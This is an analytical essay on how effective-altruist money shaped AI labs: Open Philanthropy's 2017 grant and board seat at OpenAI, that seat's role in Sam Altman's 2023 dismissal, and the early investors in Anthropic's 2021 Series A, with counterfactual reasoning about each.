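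The larger backers had other reasons. Khosla was worried about China, and Hoffman was betting that OpenAI would do something remarkable with AI. Newell's company makes Dota 2, the video game in which OpenAI's software beat leading human players in 2017. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he saw what others were achieving in AI and wanted Microsoft to compete. Altman gave much of the credit for the first Microsoft deal to Hoffman, not Open Philanthropy. Musk knew about the grant but was unimpressed, and complained to Brockman that Moskovitz had donated but "doesn't even show up personally".

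There is also little sign that the grant led others to give less. Musk made his usual $5 million gift in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy made the grant public.

### Musk's terms

The grant may have mattered most to whether OpenAI stayed out of Musk's control. In early October 2017 Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats, a commitment that they would not quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. By OpenAI's account, he might resume funding if they accepted. He was also trying to persuade them to merge OpenAI into Tesla. On 6 November Brockman ranked their options as a for-profit company with acceptable control, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own.

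Without Good Ventures' first instalment, OpenAI would have had only two or three weeks of cash left that day, and turning Musk down would have been much harder. The company might have ended up under his control or inside Tesla, or the founders might have left to start another laboratory. In any of these cases, mostly the same people would probably have gone on building AI.

Brockman, however, wrote that day that he and his colleagues had a "great position of power" that could disappear quickly. His published notes mention the donation only when recording Musk's complaint about Moskovitz, so the idea that the money helped the founders refuse is a guess.

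## What did Open Philanthropy's board seat change at OpenAI?

The seat gave Open Philanthropy a voice inside OpenAI for about four years, and later put a former Open Philanthropy employee in a position to vote for Sam Altman's dismissal. It is hard to show that the seat changed much else. The people who arranged it say it did some good but have given almost no details, and most of the decisions Karnofsky might have influenced clearly originated elsewhere.

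### The deal of March 2017

When OpenAI asked for money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed the $30 million grant, with a board seat for Karnofsky. He was to visit about once a week and oversee safety and governance with another director, whom the announcement did not name.

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted a close relationship with one of the few industry organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clearly met all three criteria. Open Philanthropy expected safety research to depend on such organisations, especially if industry came to matter more than universities, and hoped their involvement would make the subject respectable.

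Open Philanthropy also expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It explained that it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks.

Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and were Karnofsky's housemates. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers could discount its judgement, and it had talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations before deciding. The ties also limit what anyone can credit to the seat, because Karnofsky could already hear about OpenAI's safety work at home. The seat added a vote and regular access to the leadership.

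When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous because some breakthroughs might need guarding. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view on openness, so Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement left.

OpenAI's founders had begun to change their minds about openness before the grant. According to trial exhibits that The Verge summarised, Musk forwarded the others a complaint in January 2016 from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis called their enthusiasm for open-source AI dangerous and linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many effective altruists read. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. It was probably the same post that Open Philanthropy later cited in its grant announcement. If so, an argument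 from effective-altruist circles reached OpenAI through a competitor fourteen months before the movement's money did.

Open Philanthropy promised informal reviews each year and a fuller one at the end of the grant in 2020. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two still agreed about the risks. When a user of the effective altruists' forum later asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its influence, Moskovitz said, without citing any review, that he was unsure what he could legally share and that it is hard to prove what difference one director makes. He also said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

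Another participant remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes she couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. This claim is second-hand, and Open Philanthropy had an interest in believing it, but it may be true. Directors often do their most useful work in private conversations, and a review that left those out would have contained little.

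### What OpenAI got in return

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had bought the seat cheaply, since its $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. The blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, the OpenAI donor) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried mainly that newcomers a year later, rather than people who already followed the subject, would see OpenAI on the list of safety grants and take it as an endorsement.

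Commenters on his post disagreed. One doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and was hiring whomever it wanted. She suggested that perhaps OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and would have given him a seat for free, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a large share of the cash OpenAI could use.

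The second commenter was right. Good Ventures supplied more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received up to 2020, so the premise of Hoffman's argument was wrong. But Hoffman had an answer ready: if the money made OpenAI substantially bigger, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous. Only people who share his low opinion of OpenAI's work have reason to worry about that, whereas his point about endorsement should interest OpenAI's admirers too.

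Some evidence suggests that OpenAI valued a reputation for safety. In a January 2018 email published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground", and that keeping it required more work on safety and an effort to remain a nonprofit. The email reviews OpenAI's strengths at length, but the published text doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. Brockman also said that OpenAI lost recruits almost entirely over pay, which suggests that it did not need outside approval to attract them. OpenAI did not seek an endorsement of this size either, because the larger grant was Open Philanthropy's idea.

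Later critics have also argued that Open Philanthropy's approval brought OpenAI talented staff and headed off public criticism from a community that might otherwise have denounced it. The first claim is partly testable. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that people with effective-altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, far more than the money had. But he did not think the grant explained why most of them worked there. Amodei and Christiano, at least, had joined before it. Testing the second claim would require knowing what people would have said in public if Open Philanthropy had stayed away.

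Karnofsky defended the grant years later in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that OpenAI had contributed to AI progress and hype, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

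His comparison with a hypothetical company is about OpenAI as a whole, whose founders worried about AI before he joined the board, so it offers little help in judging what the seat changed. To show that, he would have to name an early decision that would have gone differently without him, and he did not name one.

### The nonprofit and the talks of 2017

OpenAI became a nonprofit without any effective-altruist money. Altman's June 2015 plan was to give the technology to a foundation. In November Musk suggested an independent charity focused on spreading the benefits of AI, although that month he also proposed an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. On 8 December 2015, fifteen months before Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI filed articles of incorporation that ruled out private gain.

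In October 2015 Altman proposed a Safety Board, beginning with himself and Musk, that would act as a "second key" for the release of anything dangerous. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. So when Open Philanthropy asked in 2017 for a director to oversee safety, the founders had already wanted board oversight of safety in principle.

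The seat could still have helped to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the first test came within six months, when the founders and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company. According to a post about Musk by OpenAI (2024), on 15 September he had his money manager, Jared Birchall, register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In a call that month, according to notes OpenAI published, Musk said he had never heard of this kind of company until Altman brought it up. Sutskever suggested that its mission could be to minimise existential risk by building "friendly AGI", meaning human-level AI that is safe for people. Yudkowsky had popularised the word "friendly" in this sense, so here too the influence came through ideas and needed no grant.

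Karnofsky was supposed to be overseeing governance, yet he hardly appears in the published record of these talks. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to one another and copied in Musk's aides. Karnofsky is not among the visible recipients, though some names are redacted. They negotiated over seats for Musk, the three founders, future investors and some independents, and nobody proposed one for Open Philanthropy. If the deal had gone through, Karnofsky would have kept his seat on the board of a nonprofit that Musk said should continue "in some form", while the research moved to a company under Musk's initial control.

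The only exhibit that shows Karnofsky trying to influence the outcome is an email Zilis sent Musk on 22 September about a conversation with Altman. Altman had told her that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and that he had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned $100 million, more than three times the grant.

This is third-hand, and Altman had a reason to pass it on. Two days earlier, Musk had said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman was assuring him that the nonprofit had a future, and mentioning a rich donor who cared about the same thing would have helped. Altman may also have supplied the figure himself, since OpenAI set out to raise that amount the following year.

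The timing makes it unlikely that Karnofsky's offer decided anything. Musk ended the negotiations on 20 September and told Brockman and Sutskever to leave or carry on as a nonprofit. The next morning, Altman said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis by the morning of the 22nd, before she spoke to Altman, that they wanted to continue with it too. Musk's refusal is enough to explain why the for-profit plan collapsed. The offer might have made the nonprofit look more affordable to Altman, but Good Ventures' total funding stayed at $30 million, and eighteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit company anyway.

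### The safety team and the Charter

OpenAI had a safety team before Karnofsky joined the board. It listed building one among the year's achievements in its tax return for 2016, according to The Verge's summary. By January 2018 the team had some influence. When the founders were considering a sale of cryptocurrency, Altman told Musk he had spoken to some of the safety staff, who had many concerns about unintended effects. The founders dropped the idea by the end of the month. Musk had also turned against it, and Brockman said his own thinking had moved the same way.

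A director who visited every week and asked about alignment could plausibly have made the safety team's work easier, since managers notice what board members ask about. But it is equally plausible that Amodei and Christiano, who worked there full time, would have built up the research without him.

OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018. Its principles included the wide distribution of benefits, long-term safety and technical leadership. OpenAI also promised that if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Karnofsky had been a director for about a year by then, and the Charter is roughly what one would expect a director with his concerns to want.

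Brockman, however, had set out much of it ten weeks earlier, in the email to Musk about the moral high ground. He wrote that OpenAI's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and the Charter describes OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty in almost the same words. He also wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a last-minute race to build AI first, and added that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The language can therefore be traced to one of the founders, though Brockman may have picked up some of it from Karnofsky, the safety team, or the many people outside OpenAI who were making the same arguments.

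### The capped-profit company

In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman now planned to raise money from four or five large companies and limit their returns to 50 times what they invested. On 31 August Altman sent Musk a term sheet. It began with a warning that investors might lose everything and would be wise to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's duty to its mission would come before any duty to make a profit, and the nonprofit's directors would owe their duties only to the nonprofit. Birchall was unimpressed and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

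OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, while Karnofsky was still a director. He had apparently disliked the idea in 2017. He may have bargained for the limit on returns and the nonprofit's control, and accepted the company because he got them. Or he may have lost the argument and stayed on because a seat was better than none. The published exhibits do not show which happened, though the board's minutes might.

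The terms can be explained without Karnofsky's influence. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because they feared he could gain sole control over AGI, so they would have agreed only to a company that prevented this. Altman also had to persuade staff who had joined a charity, and he wanted Musk's approval. He circulated the idea of a cap before OpenAI had chosen its investors, and nobody in the published emails credits it to Karnofsky.

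On paper, the change made the seat more powerful. In an October 2022 draft reply to Musk, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the structure let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had acquired one vote on the board of a laboratory with a budget of about $30 million a year. Without Open Philanthropy paying any more, the holder of that vote now helped control a company in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

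### From Karnofsky to Toner

The three-year grant ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, when he left because of a possible conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI.

Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, succeeded Karnofsky. The Wikipedia article *Helen Toner* reports that he invited her to replace him, and that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $55 million over five years. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, it mentioned that she had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. It did not mention Karnofsky or say that the seat belonged to anyone.

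Effective altruists have disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy could still fill the seat after Karnofsky left. Those who believed it no longer had a formal seat have a better case than those who assumed it had bought a permanent one and could choose who held it. Open Philanthropy announced that Karnofsky would join the board but did not mention a successor. Altman's original plan was for the directors to elect outsiders by majority vote, as most nonprofit boards do. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had also paid out its full grant, so it had no money left to withhold.

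Karnofsky evidently got to suggest Toner, and his colleagues accepted her for their own reasons. Altman praised her emphasis on safety, and Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. Open Philanthropy could not have insisted on her, and nothing suggests that she took instructions from it afterwards. But she would probably not have been a candidate without the grant, so her appointment is the clearest lasting effect of the 2017 deal.

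Tasha McCauley, another director with ties to the movement, sat on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. She was already an OpenAI director while Karnofsky was on the board, so she did not inherit his seat. How she came to join is unclear, though people sometimes assume that he chose her too.

### The dismissal of Altman

In 2021 Karnofsky was one of nine directors listed on OpenAI's website. By November 2023 Reid Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left and nobody had replaced them. The six remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner's vote had become more important only because those three had left.

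Toner had little information to vote with. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports her testimony at the 2026 trial that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 without telling the board. She learned about it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. She told the jury that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board knowing little. The 2017 plan had relied on a director who lived nearby and came in every week, but Toner worked at a think tank in Washington.

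On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Trial evidence suggests that this began with Sutskever, who, Toner testified, came to her with serious concerns about Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, and said that no single act had caused the dismissal. According to Bloomberg, Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Many people had first explained the dismissal as a move by effective altruists worried about safety, because Toner and McCauley were on the board. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a discussion on the movement's forum, includes an early comment that two of the four remaining directors belonged to its circles.

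Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the same explanation in an email to colleagues two days after the dismissal, saying that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Scott had no reason to shield the effective altruists. Sutskever, a co-founder whom Open Philanthropy had not put on the board, was therefore the first to act.

Toner's vote could still have been essential. Willison (2023) quoted an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who believed that Altman had been trying to remove Toner over a mildly critical paper. Gwern argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and gain permanent control of the board. This would explain why the other directors acted when they did. The argument is an outsider's reconstruction, and it assumes that Sutskever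 would otherwise have sided with Altman.

The vote counts in the table assume that Altman and Brockman would have voted against the dismissal, and that D'Angelo would have voted for it, as would McCauley if she was on the board.

| The board | Sutskever's vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley both present, as happened | For | 4 | 2 | Altman goes |
| Toner's seat empty | For | 3 | 2 | Altman goes |
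| An ally of Altman in Toner's seat | For | 3 | 3 | Altman stays |
| Toner's and McCauley's seats both empty | For | 2 | 2 | Altman stays |
| Toner and McCauley both present | Against | 3 | 3 | Altman stays |
| Toner's seat empty | Against | 2 | 3 | Altman stays |

If OpenAI had never created Karnofsky's seat, the other three directors who dismissed Altman could still have done so without Toner, provided Sutskever turned against him. Toner's presence was decisive only if the seat would otherwise have gone to someone loyal to Altman, or if Sutskever would not have acted without her support. Her account, in which Sutskever brought his concerns to her, makes the second possibility somewhat more likely. Altman would have kept his job if McCauley had also been absent, but there is no good evidence that the grant brought her to the board.

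Altman returned within days, and testified that he did so because the board invited him and he cared about the mission and the people. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Toner and McCauley both lost their seats. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists 29 November as the end of Toner's term. In another forum discussion, *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, one participant objected to describing the outcome in terms of who was an effective altruist, and another replied that both had literally gone. D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat.

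The seat therefore helped to remove Altman for a few days, but the attempt ended the movement's presence on the board. The day after the dismissal, a forum participant who had called the grant perhaps Open Philanthropy's best ever still thought it had been a good bet, but he worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors. If Karnofsky did have private influence between 2017 and 2021, losing the seat did not destroy everything the grant had achieved, though others have since argued that it did. But Open Philanthropy had wanted a say when transformative AI came within reach, and by then it no longer had one.

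### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. The new company does not limit investors' returns, so if Karnofsky did help create the cap, that change to OpenAI did not last.

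The new structure looks like the one the founders and Musk discussed in September 2017, a public benefit corporation alongside a surviving nonprofit. Altman had introduced the idea, Musk had registered a company to carry it out, and Karnofsky had reportedly been annoyed. The nonprofit's continued control is closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted, but OpenAI had been a nonprofit before Open Philanthropy gave it anything. In 2025, OpenAI also needed the agreement of state officials who supervise charities.

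OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the feature that most resembles Karnofsky's old role. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and reviews how the company develops and releases its models. Its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they deal with safety. This is a stronger version of the job that Open Philanthropy gave Karnofsky and one other director in 2017. But the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in September 2024, ten months after Toner and McCauley had left, and no seat on it is reserved for Open Philanthropy or its nominee. The committee also resembles the Safety Board that Altman described to Musk in October 2015, whose approval would also have been needed for any dangerous release.

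## Who financed Anthropic's start, and would it have started without them?

Jaan Tallinn led the first known investment in Anthropic, the $124 million Series A of May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also bought shares, along with at least two investors who had no known tie to effective altruism. Anthropic would probably have started without effective-altruist capital, because its founders had already left OpenAI and their record was one of the best in the field. But they might well have raised less that spring, or taken longer to raise money, since they planned to do research before they sold anything.

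### The group that left OpenAI

Anthropic has seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Mint's *IPO* reports that they left OpenAI after disagreeing with its executives over how to build AI. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that they thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. They left during the pandemic and held some of their earliest meetings in Daniela Amodei's backyard in San Francisco, according to Singh's *Anthropic*.

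The group had done much of the work that made OpenAI famous. Brown was one of its first 20 employees and had led its research engineering. Kaplan was a physics professor who had joined as a consultant, and Olah had spent three years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. When Anthropic announced its Series A, it listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and "scaling laws", which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. These formulas made spending on AI look less risky to investors, because a team that understood them could say roughly how much a model would improve with an extra $10 million of computing.

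Little is known about how Anthropic was funded before its Series A. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists no earlier sale of shares. Some investors may have made loans that later converted into Series A shares, and such loans would not appear as a separate round. If not, the founders presumably lived on their savings for the five months between OpenAI's announcement that Dario Amodei was leaving and the Series A.

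### The $124 million round

Anthropic named five investors in the Series A: Tallinn, James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt. It said there were others, but did not say how much any of them invested.

The $124 million was a lot of money for a new laboratory. OpenAI's nonprofit had taken five years to raise $133 million in donations. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, it would have lasted almost two and a half years.

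There are two published estimates of what the company was worth. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, citing PitchBook, which collects data on private investments. Forge gives $623 million, at $2.57 a share. Forge takes its valuations from certificates of incorporation, which set out how many shares a company may issue, so its total could include shares that Anthropic had set aside for staff but not yet handed out. The new investors got 20 per cent of the company on Forge's figures, and up to 27 per cent on PitchBook's if the $461 million already includes their money.

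On the narrow count, none of the $124 million was effective-altruist capital. Moskovitz's part would count if he invested through Open Philanthropy, as NDTV Profit says, but Anthropic named Moskovitz himself, and a journalist could easily have confused him with the grantmaker. Semafor describes Tallinn as a believer in effective altruism, but that is a reporter's description from 2023, and Tallinn had not declared such a belief when he invested.

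The broad count includes all three, and their share depends on how the investors divided the round. A lead investor usually buys more than anyone else. If McClave and Schmidt each bought as much as Tallinn, and everyone else bought next to nothing, Tallinn alone would have supplied a third of the money, about $41 million. A third is close to the lowest plausible share unless the unnamed investors bought a great deal. If McClave, Schmidt and the unnamed investors bought only token amounts, the share would be close to 100 per cent. More than half seems most likely, but that is a guess.

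Forge's longer list of investors does not help. It adds names such as Y Combinator and Breakthrough Energy Ventures, but it lists McClave twice, as James and as Jim. It also includes FTX Ventures in a later round, dated May 2023, when FTX Ventures had been in bankruptcy for six months.

### What the early shares are worth now

Anthropic's stock market listing could have shown who paid what. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In November it priced its shares at $83 and raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to NDTV Profit.

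American rules require a prospectus to list the shares of directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, so early investors with smaller stakes can be left out. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder held 3.6 or 3.7 per cent of Class A, the main class of shares, before the offering. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that Amazon and Google will each own more than 5 per cent of the company. About three weeks after the prospectus came out, Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* still described Tallinn's stake as undisclosed.

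The value of the whole Series A can be estimated. In May 2026 Anthropic sold shares privately at $589 each, which valued the company at $965 billion. In November the price was $83, though the company was worth far more, presumably because Anthropic had split each share into ten. The holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus support this. They are all multiples of ten, from Dario Amodei's 240,637,980 shares to the 9,410 of Reed Hastings, a director.

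If so, the 48.6 million shares sold in 2021 have become 486 million, worth about $40 billion at the offer price, or more than $320 for each dollar invested. Dilution has cut those shares from at least a fifth of the company to less than 3 per cent.

The table shows what an investor's stake would be worth if he had bought a given part of the Series A and kept every share.

| Part of the Series A | Paid in 2021 | Value at $83 a share |
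|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $31 million | $10 billion |
| Half | $62 million | $20 billion |
| Three quarters | $93 million | $30 billion |

NDTV Profit and Mint report that Tallinn's gains could run into tens of billions of dollars. His Series A shares alone could have gained that much only if he bought about half the round or more and sold very little. He may also have bought shares later, since Forge lists him in the Series B.

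The 5 per cent rule gives a rough upper limit on Tallinn's stake. The prospectus would have had to name him if he had owned more than 5 per cent of Class A shares. Judging by the founders' percentages, that was about 330 million shares, worth some $28 billion. A figure of $10 billion has also circulated, but it came from an AI system. The physicist Steve Hsu, who interviewed Tallinn for his podcast in 2026, had asked it to estimate the stake, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the answer.

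### Tallinn's two minds about the investment

Tallinn gave his fullest account to Semafor in April 2023. He had doubted the danger from AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He became an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said.

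A young company sells a limited number of shares in each funding round. If an investor who worries about AI buys them, someone who doesn't worry cannot, and the company raises the same amount either way. The worried investor could therefore own part of an AI company, with whatever information and influence come with the shares, without speeding it up.

Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. He was pleased that there would be a laboratory focused on safety, but he also thought, "this is proliferation". Another strong competitor could make the others hurry.

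Tallinn's hope of displacing careless investors and his worry about adding a competitor depend on opposite assumptions about what would have happened without him. His money could displace other money only if other investors were ready to buy the shares, in which case Anthropic would have existed anyway and he did not add a competitor. If nobody else was ready, he helped create a new competitor and displaced nobody. He could not have known in 2021 which was true, so both the hope and the worry were reasonable. But it is inconsistent to now give him both full credit for keeping out careless investors and full blame for creating Anthropic.

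Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both versions could be true if Tallinn called first to ask about the company and Amodei came back later to ask for money. Forbes.kz's report that Amodei approached others matters more than the order of the calls, because it means he had other people to ask.

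Tallinn did not want a board seat himself and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. CNBC's sources, as relayed by NDTV Profit, said he did not expect Anthropic to make money. They were speaking just as the shares were about to make him a fortune, so they may be remembering him too favorably. But their account fits what he told Semafor when the outcome was much less certain.

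By then Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. An organisation he co-founded had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark replied that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more careful than its competitors and believed it could have released Claude much earlier, but he doubted that anyone should be building such systems.

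In the interview with Hsu three years later, Tallinn described AI companies as being in a "cutthroat race". He praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, but said he had played no direct part in that decision. He said each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic's board had grown, and he found the company hard to follow because he did not live nearby. By his own account, his influence on Anthropic had become small by 2026. This bears on what displacement achieved, because keeping an indifferent investor out does some good only if the replacement can do something with the shares.

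### Moskovitz and the other early investors

Moskovitz's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic's announcement quotes Dario Amodei thanking investors who supported the company's mission, but quotes none of the investors. Moskovitz's foundation has funded AI safety research, which suggests that he wanted a safety-minded laboratory to succeed, but as a technology investor he could also have bought the shares just to make money.

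He reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If he did, that money will go to charity, but the narrow count still excludes his purchase.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research presumably invested because of its concern with long-term risks. That explanation is much less obvious for Schmidt and McClave, who may have thought that Anthropic would become valuable. Investors in the same round normally pay the same price, and Forge lists a single price for the Series A, so at least two people outside the broad count were apparently willing to buy at Tallinn's price. There is no way to know whether they would have bought without him. Small investors often wait for someone else to lead, because the lead investor negotiates the price and checks the company.

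### Could Anthropic have found the money elsewhere?

The founders had a good case to make to ordinary investors. They had helped build GPT-3, and OpenAI was already selling access to it. Vinod Khosla and Microsoft had put money into OpenAI in 2019, when it had neither a product nor a plan for one. Money was also unusually easy to raise in 2021, a record year for American venture capital. Schmidt alone could have funded the whole round many times over. He may not have wanted to, but the founders needed only one or two people like him.

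Other companies started by well-known AI researchers raised large sums in the following year, mostly from ordinary technology investors. One of Cohere's founders had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Adept's founders included two more of the transformer's inventors and a former head of engineering at OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with Reid Hoffman and another DeepMind researcher.

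| Company | Date | Sum raised | What it meant to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | Safer AI systems, with research first |
| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Language models for businesses |
| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | The same |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | AI that operates office software |
| Inflection | May 2022 | $225 million | AI that people talk to in ordinary language |

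These companies show that people other than effective altruists were willing to finance a new AI laboratory before ChatGPT. Inflection, the most striking case, raised nearly twice as much as Anthropic within months of starting, with no product.

All of these rounds came after Anthropic's, though. The nearest in time, Cohere's in September 2021, raised a third as much. Investors may also have been more willing to back Cohere and Adept because Anthropic had just raised money at a high valuation. If so, Tallinn was partly responsible for some of the funding that seems to show he was replaceable.

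Inflection's founders could raise money from people who already trusted them, much as the Amodeis could from Tallinn. Hoffman was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that backed the company. Without effective-altruist money, Anthropic's founders would have had to persuade investors who knew them less well.

Their plan would have made this harder. Dario Amodei said in the announcement that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". It had no product and gave no date for one. Much of its research was meant to make AI systems easier to understand and control, which customers might one day value but were not yet requesting. Cohere, by contrast, could tell investors which businesses would pay for its models.

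A conventional investor might still have funded Anthropic, but on other terms. It would most likely have demanded a lower share price, a seat on the board, or a promise to start selling something within a year or two. A large technology company might have wanted Anthropic to use its computers or give it first use of the models. The founders might have especially disliked that, since OpenAI had made a similar arrangement with Microsoft before they left.

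None of these demands would have stopped Anthropic from starting. They might have pushed it to sell products earlier, and a company that had to please customers in 2022 might not have delayed Claude's release. If so, the early investors may have affected what Anthropic did in its first two years more than whether it existed.

If Tallinn really did not expect a profit, he may have accepted a price or plan that a profit-seeking lead investor would have refused. Schmidt and McClave apparently accepted the same price, which is some evidence against this, but if they invested less, they also had less to lose.

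### Why laboratories funded after ChatGPT prove little

Since the end of 2022, famous researchers have raised large sums without a product. The French company Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, weeks after it started. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024. These later rounds don't establish that Anthropic's founders could have done the same in 2021.

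But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, changed what investors believed. It soon had more users than almost any new product in history, which showed investors that ordinary people would pay for a language model and gave them reason to worry about missing the next OpenAI. Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic, which Semafor described as recent in April 2023, became public after ChatGPT's release. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding. The Series A was less than 0.1 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest came after ChatGPT, so it is almost no evidence of how easily Anthropic could raise money in the spring of 2021.

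A second problem with this kind of comparison, including those with Cohere, Adept and Inflection, is that it covers only laboratories that raised money. Researchers who asked for money in 2021, were turned down and went back to their jobs left hardly any trace, so the comparison cannot show how often good teams failed to get funding.

### Would the founders have left anyway?

The group of seven had left good jobs at OpenAI before the Series A, which is the strongest evidence that Anthropic did not need this money to start. If they had failed to find investors, they could have started smaller, paid themselves little and raised money once they had results to show.

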